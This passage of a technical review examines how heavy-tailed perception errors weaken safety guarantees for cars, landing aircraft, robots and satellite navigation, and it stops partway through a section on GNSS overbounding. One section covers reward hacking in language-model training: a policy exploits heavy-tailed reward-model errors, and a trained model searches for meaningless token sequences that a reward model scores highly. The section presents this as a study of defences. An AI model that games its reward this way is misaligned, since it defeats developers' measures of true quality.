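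The fitted values of ν were all well above 2, so the errors had finite variance and the tails were not extreme. The Student-t distribution fits the range that Klushyn and colleagues tested, but coverage levels up to 99% provide little evidence about errors that occur once in 10,000 images. Using the distribution to estimate one-in-a-million errors would require more evidence.

Some perception errors look close to normally distributed. In *A Spatial Calibration Method for Robust Cooperative Perception*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained PointPillars, a lidar-based detector, on simulated traffic scenes from the OPV2V dataset. They found that its position errors approximately followed a normal distribution in both horizontal directions, with larger errors along the direction of travel. Errors were similarly distributed in a second set of scenes modelled on Culver City, California. However,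 they judged the fit from a histogram, which shows the tail of a distribution poorly, and simulated lidar leaves out many of the sources of large errors on real roads.

The same detector's heading errors mostly lay between −20 and 20 degrees. But Song, Xie and colleagues note that detectors often report a vehicle as facing the opposite way, and in a separate test they reversed the heading of half the objects to imitate this. A reversed heading is an error of 180 degrees, and no normal distribution describes a mixture of small errors and complete reversals. The errors are still bounded, because no heading can be wrong by more than 180 degrees, but a bound that large is almost useless to a controller.

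### Landing by camera

Aircraft landing should suit learned perception better than city traffic does, since runways are rigid, flat and marked in standard ways. Klushyn and colleagues, several of whom work for Airbus, also tested their method on runway images, where the normal model was much better calibrated. Part of the reason may be that runway images contain no left and right legs to confuse. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) also reports well-calibrated estimates on a dataset of runway images, with uncertainties smaller than a pixel.

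Evidence from real flights is harder to find. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes a public dataset for landing systems, reports that work on vision-based landing typically uses proprietary data or a single simulator. Outsiders therefore can't check how the errors are distributed or which conditions the data include.

*FalconWing* (2025) describes ten real landings by a very light model aircraft in an indoor arena. The arena had no motion-capture system, so the researchers put powder on the landing gear and measured the marks it left on the runway. The marks show where the aircraft touched down, but not how wrong its perception was during the approach. The researchers also replayed the ten landings in a simulator, where the camera-based controller touched down 0.37 metres from the centreline on average, compared with 0.15 metres for a controller that knew the true state. Ten landings in one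 room support the claim that the system can land, but they are far too few to estimate a bound that should fail once in thousands of approaches.

### Missed and phantom objects

All these position errors are for objects that the detector found. A missed object has no position error, and neither does a phantom, a reported object that does not exist. Klushyn and colleagues therefore exclude such cases from their calibration tests. Taylor and colleagues point out that conformal methods that calibrate only the boxes around detected objects do not account for misses either.

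One could count a miss as an infinite error. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) does this when comparing the perceived distance to a vehicle ahead with the distance required for safety. A detector that finds 90% of objects then has at most 90% coverage for any finite ε, however precisely it locates the objects it finds. For the car with a camera, a missed vehicle may also appear as a large but finite error. If the network misses the car 20 metres ahead and reports the next one at 60 metres, the measured gap is 40 metres too long.

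Whether an error counts as a miss or a position error depends on the rule for matching detections to real objects. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) matches a detection to an object only if their centres are within 2 metres of each other. A car reported 2.1 metres from its true position therefore counts as one missed car and one false detection, not as a position error. Because this rule excludes all position errors above 2 metres, the remaining errors can look bounded and light-tailed even when the detector's behaviour is neither.

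Kaul and colleagues studied misses and phantoms from three systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, a second collection of recorded drives. They followed each error over time and calculated how hard the car would have had to brake. One system tracked a phantom more than 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. A car that braked for it throughout would have slowed by about 26 kilometres per hour. Another system failed to match a real car in its own lane for about 16 seconds, during which the required braking peaked at a moderate 2.4 metres per second squared.

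Most errors were much less serious. Depending on the system and the type of error, 65% to 93% fell below the chosen thresholds for concern. On nuScenes, about 22% of the missed cars would have required hard braking according to the calculation, but roughly 90% of these were outside the car's path, often in an oncoming lane. That leaves about 2% of missed cars that were in the way and close or slow enough to require hard braking. Counting every miss as a failure therefore greatly exaggerates the danger, but excluding all misses would omit the most serious ones. Kaul and colleagues warn that their scores are for finding candidate failures and do not establish that any of them is safety-critical.

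In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) examined how such errors affect a planner, the component that chooses the car's path. They trained a model to imitate the mistakes of camera-based detectors, including misses, false detections and duplicates of one vehicle at several distances along the same line of sight. They then used the model to search for plausible mistakes that would cause a crash, and raised a learned planner's collision rate by up to 85%. Because they searched for harmful errors, this figure measures how vulnerable the planner is, not how often it would crash on the road.

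### Clusters of errors

Long runs of bad images are far more likely when errors cluster than when they are independent. Suppose one image in 1,000 is bad. If errors are independent, the chance that 17 given images are all bad is 1 in 10⁵¹. If bad images occur only in runs of 17, a run comes about every 28 minutes at ten images a second. Such a run can be long enough for a collision in the braking example.

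Real errors are much closer to the second case, as the 16-second miss and the 19-second phantom illustrate. Oboril and colleagues count every frame as a new situation. They concede that this treats one miss lasting 500 frames the same as 100 misses of five frames each, though the two differ greatly in practice.

Errors also cluster by place. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, searched unlabeled recordings for cars that a detector had missed. Their program tracked each detected car through later images and flagged a possible miss when the detector lost a car that the tracker could still follow. A classifier then removed flags that were probably wrong. When they plotted the remaining flags on a map, several intersections in Oxford had about twice the error rate of others that looked similar. The factor of two is approximate because the method can't find a car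 that the detector never reports, and nobody checked the Oxford flags by hand.

A pattern like this matters more for a fleet than for one car. If a certain junction causes a network to make errors, every vehicle that uses it is likely to fail there, and a commuter may drive through that junction twice a day. An average error rate for the whole city would hide this, just as an average over daylight and dusk hides the failures at dusk.

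Conditions in a scene also predict perception errors. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) analyses which pedestrians detectors miss on nuScenes. Every detector did better when more of the pedestrian was visible, so misses concentrate among people who are partly hidden, such as someone stepping out from behind a parked van. Distance is another factor, and *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2026) proposes rating a perception system by the farthest distance at which it reliably detects an object. Hanselmann and colleagues add that errors can be correlated across groups of objects in the same scene, so a planner may receive several wrong positions at once.

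### The measurements side by side

The table collects the main measurements, together with the simulated landings that Li, Yang and colleagues used to test their perception contract.

| Task | Assumed bound or error model | Measured coverage or error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unfamiliar obstacles with lidar, simulated (Yun and Azizan) | No margin | Not applicable | Collisions in 18% of runs |
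| Same task | Margin from SCOD scores | 20.6% for distance, 54.4% for direction | No collisions, 3.9% of runs stalled |
| Same task | Margin from ensemble scores | 70.3% for distance, 99.99% for direction | No collisions, 66.3% of runs stalled |
| Landing with a camera, simulated (Li, Yang and colleagues) | Every output inside the contract | 98.6% of outputs | All 30 landings met the specification |
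| Detecting objects at night (Taylor and colleagues) | At most 20% missed, calibrated on clear days | 28–36% missed | 43–117 false alarms per image to restore the limit |
| Detecting objects in fog (Taylor and colleagues) | At most 20% missed, one threshold for all weather | 25.1% missed | Separate threshold for fog needed |
| Locating body joints (Klushyn and colleagues) | Normal distribution | Coverage wrong by 5.5–6.6 points on average | Student-t model wrong by 0.2–0.6 points |
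| Locating vehicles in unusual traffic (*SIREN-Bench*) | None stated | Position wrong by about 0.55 m, velocity by over 3.1 m/s | Speeds unreliable although positions look correct |

No study here takes the ε from many published certificates and measures how often, and for how long, the error exceeds it in the conditions of use. Only the perception contract work comes close, since researchers tested the same bound that their proof uses, though in simulation. The other rows measure different quantities on different tasks, so averaging their results into one figure would be meaningless. They do show that ordinary changes such as nightfall can easily push coverage well below the intended level.

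### The error rate that safety requires

Oboril and colleagues derived the perception error rate needed to meet a safety target. They considered cars following other vehicles on German motorways, and counted only collisions likely to cause severe or fatal injuries as failures. In 2019, drivers travelled 252.8 billion kilometres on these roads and had 19,980 such accidents. At an average of 100 kilometres per hour, that is one accident about every 130,000 hours. They suggested that an automated car should be 10 to 100 times better than a human driver, and used a million hours between failures as one target.

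A missed vehicle causes a crash only in some situations, for instance when the vehicle ahead is braking or the car is closing in on it quickly. From 150 hours of drone recordings, Oboril and colleagues estimated that a car spends about 20% of its time in such situations. The failure rate is then

failures per hour = severe misses per hour × 0.2

and a million hours between failures allows at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour, or one in 200,000 hours. At ten images a second, this is one in about 7 billion images.

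In the paper's example, PointPillars made three severe misses on 1.4 hours of recorded lidar data, lasting 17 frames in total. That is about 12 bad frames per hour, though the paper mistakenly prints the rate as per second. The resulting time between failures is about 0.4 hours. If each miss counts once however long it lasts, the rate is about two per hour, which is still some 400,000 times too high.

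The comparison puts the detector at a disadvantage in several ways. PointPillars was a research system that found only about 90% of objects using a single sensor, whereas a commercial car would combine several. Oboril and colleagues also assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still and that the car was driving at the speed limit. However, multiplying the two rates favours the detector, because it treats misses as independent of dangerous situations. If heavy spray both hides vehicles and makes drivers brake, misses and dangerous situations coincide more often than the calculation implies.

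The target is also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that severe misses are rarer than one in 200,000 hours, a company would need about 600,000 hours of representative driving without one, or 60 million kilometres at motorway speed. It would also have to check that no miss had gone unnoticed. With less data, engineers have to extrapolate from recorded errors to much larger and rarer ones, so the answer depends on the tail they assume.

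## What heavy-tailed errors do to a guarantee

Suppose the errors of the car's camera average zero and have a standard deviation σ of 10 centimetres, so the half-metre bound is 5σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that an image's error exceeds the bound is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. At ten images a second, that happens 0.02 times an hour, or about once every two days of continuous driving. If the errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 3 and the same σ, the probability is 0.32%, and it happens about 117 times an hour.

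A short test can easily miss the difference. About 4.6% of the normal errors are larger than 2σ (20 centimetres), compared with 4.1% of the Student-t errors, so a tester who counted errors above that threshold would rate the Student-t camera slightly better.

The gap widens for rarer failures. The car is in danger only when the camera over-estimates the distance ahead. To keep the chance of an over-estimate larger than the margin at one in a million per image, the designers need a margin of 4.75σ, or 48 centimetres, for the normal distribution and about 60σ, or 6 metres, for the Student-t. If they know only σ, they can use Cantelli's inequality,

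Pr(e ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

which holds for every error distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It gives a margin of about 1,000σ, or 100 metres. The inequality is not being careless here. A camera that over-estimates by 100 metres once in a million images, and is otherwise off by a tenth of a millimetre, also has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres.

Longer missions contain larger errors, but how much larger depends on the tail. The table gives the error size that the camera exceeds on average once in a given time. The last column gives the largest value possible for any distribution with this σ.

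| Driving time | Images | Normal | Student-t, ν = 3 | Only σ known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 0.31 m | 0.63 m | 2.4 m |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 0.42 m | 2.5 m | 19 m |
| 1,000 hours | 36 million | 0.56 m | 25 m | 600 m |

As the number of images n increases, the normal column grows roughly as √(2 ln n), the Student-t column as the cube root of n, and the last column as √n. If errors are normal, a team can test for an hour, add 15 centimetres to the largest error it saw, and have a reasonable bound for 1,000 hours, whereas with Student-t errors it would have to multiply the largest error by ten.

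### Barrier proofs and the size of a single jump

The barrier proofs described earlier need a hard bound on the error. Other proofs allow random errors but limit them in some other way that usually excludes heavy tails. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, study a system that moves in discrete steps under random disturbances. They require the controller to keep the expected value of h after each step at or above κ times its current value, where κ is at most 1. They then use Freedman's inequality to bound the probability that h falls below zero within K steps.

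The inequality needs two numbers. The first is a limit D on how far h can fall below its expected value in one step, and the second is a limit σ² on the variance of h in each step. With m = κᴷh(x₀)/D and v = Kσ²/D², where x₀ is the starting state, the probability of leaving the safe set is at most

(v/(m + v))^(m + v) · eᵐ

Suppose a robot starts 1 metre inside its limit, κ is 1, and random disturbances move it with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per step for 600 steps. If no single disturbance can exceed 5 centimetres, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.13% on the probability of failure. If the maximum disturbance is 50 centimetres, the bound rises to 5%, and if it is 5 metres, the bound is 50%. The variance is the same in all three cases. If the disturbances have no maximum, as with a normal or a Student-t distribution, the theorem provides no guarantee.

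An older method, based on Ville's inequality, does not require a limit on jumps or variance, so it also covers heavy-tailed errors, provided that the controller can meet the condition on the expected value. It requires h to have a maximum value B, and the failure probability is at most 1 − κᴷh(x₀)/B. This guarantee is weak. A system that starts with h at nine tenths of its maximum may fail with probability 10%, and reducing that to one in a million requires h to start within a millionth of the maximum.

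In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) replace the hard limit on jumps with a limit on their probability. They show that if h falls more than D below its expected value with probability at most ζ(D) in each step, adding Kζ(D) to Freedman's bound accounts for these larger drops. The designer can choose D. A smaller D reduces the Freedman term but increases Kζ(D), because drops larger than D are more likely.

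For the robot above with normal disturbances, a D of 5 centimetres gives a total bound of about 0.14%, hardly worse than with a hard limit. With Student-t disturbances of the same variance, the second term alone is 97% at that D, which makes the bound useless. The best D is about 24 centimetres, which gives a bound of 2.4%. The theorem therefore extends to heavy tails, but the guarantee in this example is 17 times weaker. It still requires a finite variance, which rules out power-law tails with an exponent of 2 or less, and the designer has to know ζ.

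Kaypak and colleagues work out ζ only for light or moderately heavy tails, and their simulations use normal noise. Their learned barrier function stays between −1 and 1, so it can never drop by more than 2, however large the disturbance. This satisfies Freedman's condition by construction, but D = 2 is large on that scale. They also set κ to 0.95 in simulations that last up to 1,000 or 2,000 steps. Since 0.95 to the power of 1,000 is about 5 × 10⁻²³, both theorems' upper bounds on the failure probability are practically 100% over a full run, although the simulations may still show that the controller works well.

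Unbounded noise also limits how long a guarantee can last. In an example from Cosner and colleagues, a state must stay between −1 and 1, but normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to whatever position the controller chooses. Even the best choice, zero, fails more than 30% of the time at each step, so the system is certain to fail eventually. With smaller noise or lighter tails, failure takes longer, but safety still cannot be guaranteed forever.

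Lin and Egerstedt (2026), in *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation*, do not require a limit on jumps, and they allow for errors in the estimated state. They instead assume normal noise and require some of the resulting quantities to be sub-Gaussian, which they call a mild assumption. It is mild for a sensor whose errors have light tails, but it would be false for the networks that Klushyn and colleagues tested, whose errors fitted a Student-t distribution much better than a normal one.

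### Sub-Gaussian errors

Model predictive control plans a short way ahead at every step, applies the first action of the plan and then plans again. Ao, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise*, prove a safety guarantee for a controller of this type when both motion and measurement are noisy. They define a sub-Gaussian error e with mean zero by

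E[exp(s·e)] ≤ exp(c²s²/2) for every number s

where E means the average. The constant c, called the variance proxy, plays the part of the standard deviation, and the designer must know it.

The margin follows in two lines. A non-negative quantity reaches a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level. Applied to exp(s·e), this gives Pr(e ≥ m) ≤ exp(c²s²/2 − sm), which is smallest at s = m/c², where it equals exp(−m²/2c²). For a failure probability p, the margin is therefore

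m = c√(2 ln(1/p))

At a probability of one in a million, this margin is 5.26c, compared with 4.75σ for a normal distribution. The margin is about a tenth larger, but the designer needs to know only c, not the shape of the distribution, which may change over time. For Student-t errors, no value of c satisfies the definition, because the average on its left side is infinite for every s except zero: exp(s·e) grows faster than any power of e shrinks.

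Ao and colleagues argue that the assumption suits perception from images, since any error that is bounded and averages zero is sub-Gaussian. That is correct, but c can be far larger than the standard deviation. Suppose a camera is wrong by 40 metres in one image in 10,000, equally often in each direction, and is otherwise nearly exact. Its standard deviation is 0.4 metres, but the smallest valid c is about 9 metres. The margin for a one-in-a-million risk is then 47 metres, which is more than the camera's largest possible error.

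The theorem also requires each error to average zero given all the earlier ones. If low sun makes the network overestimate the gap for several seconds, this condition fails even if every error is small, because after the first few bad images the next error will probably be an overestimate too.

### Wasserstein sets

In the Wasserstein set that Cherenson and colleagues use, no error may move more than β from the reference distribution. The more common sets limit an average instead. In the simplest, moving a fraction q of the probability by a distance d adds q × d to a total that may not exceed a radius ρ.

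With ρ = 1 centimetre, one error in a hundred could grow by 1 metre, or one in a million by 10 kilometres. The set therefore includes heavy-tailed distributions even if the reference is normal, which makes it hard to guarantee that large errors are very rare. If no reference error exceeds half a metre and the designers add a margin of 1 metre, errors under the worst distribution in the set exceed the 1.5-metre total with probability ρ divided by 1 metre, or 1%. To reduce that to one in a million with the same margin, they need a ρ of a thousandth of a millimetre.

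Only a great deal of data could justify such a small radius. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) describes how designers usually choose the radius. They centre the set on recorded data and use a theorem that gives how large ρ must be for the set to contain the true distribution with high probability. The theorem assumes that the true distribution is light-tailed, so it gives no such guarantee when the true distribution is heavy-tailed, even though the set includes heavy-tailed distributions.

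Martin and Belgioioso also calculate how many samples are enough to bring a controller's cost within a given tolerance of the best possible cost. In their bound, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of samples by 2ᵈ, where d is the number of random values in a run. For a ten-step run with two state variables and one measurement, d is 30 and the factor is about a billion. The bound is an upper limit, so far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

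In *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) let an opponent pick a new distribution from the set at every step, after seeing the state. This covers errors whose distribution changes with the situation. But they take the radius as given, and their theorem still requires all disturbances to lie in a bounded region.

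### Fitting the tail

*Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (Ye and Tang, 2026) sets the margins of a predictive controller using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Ye and Tang assume that the disturbances are independent and come from one distribution, and that the probability of a disturbance exceeding a large size r falls roughly as r^−ν for some unknown ν. The disturbances don't have to be bounded or have finite variance. They act on the motion, but over-estimates from a camera would enter the calculation in the same way if they met these assumptions.

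The controller plans a path that ignores the disturbances, and a fixed feedback rule pulls the system back towards it. The deviation from the path after i steps is then a weighted sum of i disturbances. When normal disturbances add up to a large deviation, several of them have usually pushed the same way. When heavy-tailed ones do, a single huge disturbance is usually responsible, so the probability of a large deviation is close to the sum of the probabilities that each disturbance would cause it alone. This gives a margin of

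mᵢ = (Sᵢ/p)^(1/ν)

for a failure probability p, where Sᵢ adds up the contributions of the i disturbances. The feedback rule affects Sᵢ but not ν. Better feedback can therefore shrink the margin by a constant factor, but no linear feedback rule can make the deviations light-tailed.

Before the machine runs, the method estimates ν by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which disturbances exceed a high threshold. This distribution is the standard model for such excesses. The controller then solves the same kind of optimisation problem as before, with a larger margin. With ν = 3, making failure a thousand times rarer requires a margin 10 times larger, compared with about 32 times larger under Cantelli's inequality.

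One large disturbance can keep the system near or over its limit for several steps, so violations can come in clusters. Ye and Tang measure this clustering with the extremal index θ, where 1/θ is the average number of steps in a cluster. To limit the chance of any violation in a plan of N steps to about p, they allow each step a violation probability of −ln(1 − p)/(θN). Because of the clustering, this is less strict than dividing p among the N steps.

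They tested the method on a simulated pair of chemical reactors with Student-t disturbances (ν = 3). The controller had to keep a temperature below a limit while aiming for a value above it, so it always ran as close to the limit as its margin allowed. The target violation rate was 0.1% of steps. A margin based on the normal distribution gave 0.72%, and the extreme-value margin gave 0.11%. The extreme-value margin also kept the reactor cooler, on average 7.06 units below the limit instead of 3.64. With the correction for clusters, the chance of at least one excess deviation in a 12-step plan fell from 1.2% to 0.15%.

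A simulated wheeled robot that had to pass an obstacle did less well. It came too close in 32.3% of 300 runs with the normal margin, 3.0% with the extreme-value margin, and 2.7% with the cluster correction. The last two figures differ by a single run. The theorems do not strictly apply because the robot's motion is nonlinear. Ye and Tang add that the controller re-estimates the tail at each step from a limited number of simulated samples.

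In both tests the disturbances were independent, and the clusters came only from the machine's response. The assumptions exclude clusters in the disturbances themselves, such as the runs of bad images that low sun or a dirty lens produces. *Approximate Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Time Invariant Systems with Heavy-tailed Disturbances*, by Priore, Oishi and Petersen (2022), handles one form of dependence in planning for groups of satellites. It divides normally distributed disturbances by a common random factor, so if the factor is unusually small, every disturbance in the mission is large. This suits a thruster or sensor that is faulty throughout the mission. But the method assumes that ν and the other parameters are known.

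### How little data says about the tail

ν is hard to estimate precisely. The simulated reactor's margins came from 20,000 samples, and a simulator can always generate more. Suppose a team instead has 20,000 independent camera errors with σ = 10 centimetres, fits a power law to the largest 1% and estimates ν as 3. Even if the tail follows a power law exactly, the 95% confidence interval for ν runs from about 2.6 to 3.4. The margin that an error has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding could then be anywhere from 3.8 to 9.1 metres.

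With 1,000 images, only ten errors lie in the top 1%. The interval for ν runs from 1.4 to 5.1, and the margin could be from 1.6 to 160 metres. When ν is at the lower end of its interval, the variance is infinite, so Cantelli's inequality does not apply either. If the images are consecutive, they are not independent, and the range is even wider.

These intervals also assume that the tail follows the same pattern beyond the data as within it. If the largest errors in the test come from blurred images, but missed vehicles cause much larger ones outside it, fitting the blur errors carefully will not reveal the larger ones. Ye and Tang suggest that a designer can at least use the estimator to detect light-tailed data, since its value then fails to settle. But the value may also fail to settle simply because there are only ten large errors. Satellite navigation engineers use overbounds, which the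 next section describes, instead of fitting the tail exactly.

### Physical limits and outlier rejection

An engineer may object that all real errors are bounded. If the network cannot output a gap of more than 100 metres, it cannot overestimate the gap by more than 100 metres, and a distribution with a largest value is light-tailed by definition.

The physical limit does bound the error, but it hardly helps. Cutting off the Student-t distribution at 100 metres removes only errors that occur about four times in ten billion images. The margin for a one-in-a-million risk is still 6 metres, and the camera's error still exceeds the half-metre bound over a hundred times an hour. If the designers instead use the physical limit as ε, the car must keep an estimated gap of 105 metres to be sure of a true gap of 5. The network never outputs an estimate that large, so the car can never move. Freedman's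 inequality has the same problem. The robot above had a physical limit of 5 metres on each jump, and its guarantee still allowed failure half the time.

Software can impose a tighter limit by discarding readings that make no sense. If the relative speed of two cars never exceeds 50 metres per second, the gap can change by at most 5 metres between images, so a reading that jumps from 20 to 60 metres must be wrong. This works well for isolated outliers, and the errors that remain may really be bounded and light-tailed.

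Rejecting outliers works only if the software can recognise them. An error that grows by 10 centimetres per image passes the test every time and reaches 3 metres after three seconds. The first reading of a new object has no earlier reading to compare with. Correct readings can also look wrong. When another car cuts in, the gap may drop from 40 to 10 metres in a single image, and a filter may discard this important reading. When low sun spoils 17 images in a row, rejecting them all leaves the car with no measurement for 1.7 seconds. A certificate that relies on rejection must therefore bound both the errors that get through and the time the car can go without a reading.

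### The same failure in language-model training

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect people's judgements of responses, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model to score highly. The reward model is imperfect, so its score U is the sum of the response's true value V and an error X. To limit the harm from X, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

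maximise E[U] − β·KL(P‖Q), where KL(P‖Q) = Σ P·ln(P/Q)

Here Q is the probability of each response under the original model, P is the probability under the new one, and the sum runs over all responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two models are the same. The penalty resembles a bounded-error assumption because it relies on the reward model being accurate enough for responses close to the original ones.

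*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this fails if X is heavy-tailed. For any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy (a rule for choosing responses) achieves that reward while staying within that divergence of the original model. If V is light-tailed, any gain in true value that such policies have over the original model disappears as the divergence approaches zero. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

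The construction is simple. Pick a high score t and raise the probability of responses that score above it to 10/t. Their score is at least t, so this adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence is close to

(10/t) · ln((10/t) / Q(U > t))

and depends on how rare such responses were originally. Suppose Q(U > t) is t⁻³, a power-law tail. For t = 1,000, the new model gives these responses 1% of the time and the divergence is 0.15. For t = 1,000,000, it gives them once in 100,000 times and the divergence is only 0.0003, for the same gain in reward. If Q(U > t) is e⁻ᵗ instead, the divergence is about 10 in both cases. The logarithm of an exponential tail grows as fast as t itself, which cancels the factor 1/t. The logarithm of a power-law tail grows far more slowly.

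When errors have light tails, the penalty can work as intended. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(U/β) and rescales. If X and V are independent, this factor splits into exp(X/β) and exp(V/β), so valuable responses gain probability whatever the errors are. As β shrinks, the average value rises without limit if V has no upper limit. The argument is simplest when the tails fall faster than any exponential, as those of a normal distribution do. If the error is exactly exponential, no best policy exists once β is small enough.

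Independence is a strong condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which X is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary responses (V between −1 and 1), and X is zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. Yet a policy that selects for very high scores ends up choosing ordinary responses with large positive errors, because these are more common than responses with very high V. Something similar may explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising a reward model too hard reduces true quality, even though reward models appear light-tailed.

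That last observation comes from measurements on two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with extreme scores, but found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the reward by less than 0.03.

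This is reassuring about those two models, but 30,000 samples provide as little evidence about one-in-a-billion responses as about one-in-a-billion camera errors. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. The objection about physical limits can also be raised here, since a model with a finite context can produce only finitely many responses, and their scores therefore have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues answer that a distribution is "effectively" heavy-tailed if it follows a heavy-tailed pattern up to sufficiently large values.

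The theorem also doesn't prove that training will find the bad policies. A response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ will almost certainly not turn up by chance in a training run, so the optimiser would have to reach it through intermediate steps. Developers can also rule out the problem by capping the reward. Capping is harmless if extreme scores are always mistakes, but a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both were beyond the cap.

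### Rényi divergence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose keeping the reward uncapped and changing the penalty. The Rényi divergence of order a, for a above 1, is

D(P‖Q) = ln(Σ Q·(P/Q)ᵃ) / (a − 1)

and it approaches the KL divergence as a approaches 1. The KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio P/Q before averaging, so even an enormous ratio costs little if the response is rare. The Rényi divergence raises the ratio to a power first.

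In the power-law example, giving 1% of the probability to responses above t = 1,000 incurs a penalty of 11.5 with order 2, compared with 0.15 under KL. Moving to t = 1,000,000 raises the order-2 penalty to 18.4, whereas the KL penalty fell to 0.0003. Because the order-2 penalty rises as responses become more extreme, it removes the incentive to seek them out. It also changes the best policy. Under a KL penalty, a response's weight grows exponentially with its score, whereas under order 2 the weight is zero below a threshold and then grows in proportion to the excess. A response 100 points above the threshold therefore gets ten times the weight of one 10 points above it.

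Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the average reward a policy can reach. The theorem covers tails that fall like exp(−(t/K)ʷ), where K sets the scale and w may be less than 1. Tails with w below 1 are heavy but still lighter than any power law. For power laws, the calculation above shows that order 2 can help if ν is more than 2. If ν is 1.5, the construction's order-2 Rényi divergence falls to zero as t grows, and the original problem returns. A higher order is then needed, and choosing it requires knowing something about ν. The theorem limits only the score from the reward model, so it does not guarantee better responses.

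Choosing the best of n sampled responses offers similar protection without a penalty. It can make a response at most n times as likely as before, so one with an original probability of 10⁻¹⁸ still almost never appears. Zhang and colleagues show that, for the tails in their theorem, the average score grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/w).

They also trained language models with both penalties. In one set of experiments, they made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. A stronger reward model, which was not used in training, served as the measure of true quality. With the KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and then levelled off. In a second experiment, the trained model attacked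 a reward model by searching for meaningless token sequences with high scores, so the extreme rewards came from the reward model's weaknesses. The results followed the same pattern.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the Rényi penalty. Zhang and colleagues gave every penalty the same weight β, but for any policy the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence and increases with the order. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger penalty overall, which a larger β would also provide. Tuning β separately for each penalty, and having people rather than another reward model judge the responses, would show how much of the benefit comes from how the penalty treats the tail.

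## How satellite navigation bounds heavy-tailed errors

Aviation has certified satellite positioning for decades, even though its errors are occasionally large. A satellite navigation receiver times radio signals from several satellites, converts the times into distances and computes its position from them. Most distance errors are small, but signals that bounce off buildings and inaccuracies in the satellites' reported orbits and clocks cause large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts. Airliners use these positions to descend through cloud, under rules that limit how often a dangerous error may go unnoticed.

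### One approach to a runway

The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate. On an LPV-200 approach, satellites guide the aircraft down to 200 feet. *Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a vertical limit of 35 metres for this approach, and the magazine Coordinates gives a horizontal limit of 40 metres. The integrity risk is the probability that the true error exceeds the alert limit and the crew gets no warning within a set delay, called the time to alert. The receiver cannot observe its own error, so it computes a protection level, a bound set so that the probability of the error exceeding it undetected is no greater than the permitted risk. For the car with a camera, the alert limit would be the largest error the controller can withstand, and the protection level would be an ε recalculated throughout the drive.

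*Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, by Thys, Macabiau and colleagues, derives the permitted risk from an accident target of one lost aircraft in 100 million approaches. At about ten incidents per accident, this allows one incident in 10 million approaches, half from misleading positions and half from sudden loss of guidance. Crews catch some misleading positions, so the calculation multiplies that half by seven, which permits 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ misleading positions per approach. Of this, 2 × 10⁻⁷ is for causes outside the aircraft, which the navigation system's monitoring must handle.

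The error in height is a weighted sum of the distance errors, with weights that depend on where the satellites are in the sky. If the distance errors are independent and each has a normal bound, the height error also has a normal bound, with standard deviation σ. Suppose half of the 2 × 10⁻⁷ is for ordinary errors and, for now, no satellite is faulty. The vertical protection level is then 5.33σ. With σ = 5 metres, it is 27 metres, and the approach continues. If the receiver then loses a satellite and σ rises to 7 metres, the protection level becomes 37 metres. This exceeds the alert limit, so the system raises an alert and the crew abandons the approach, even though the true error may have been only one metre throughout.

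### Bounds that survive addition

This calculation needs a normal bound for errors that are not normally distributed. Engineers obtain one by overbounding, which means replacing the real distribution with a simpler one that assigns at least as much probability to large errors. Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* traces the method to a paper that Bruce DeCleene published in 2000. Let F(x) be the probability that the real error is at most x, and B(x) the same probability under the bound. DeCleene's condition is

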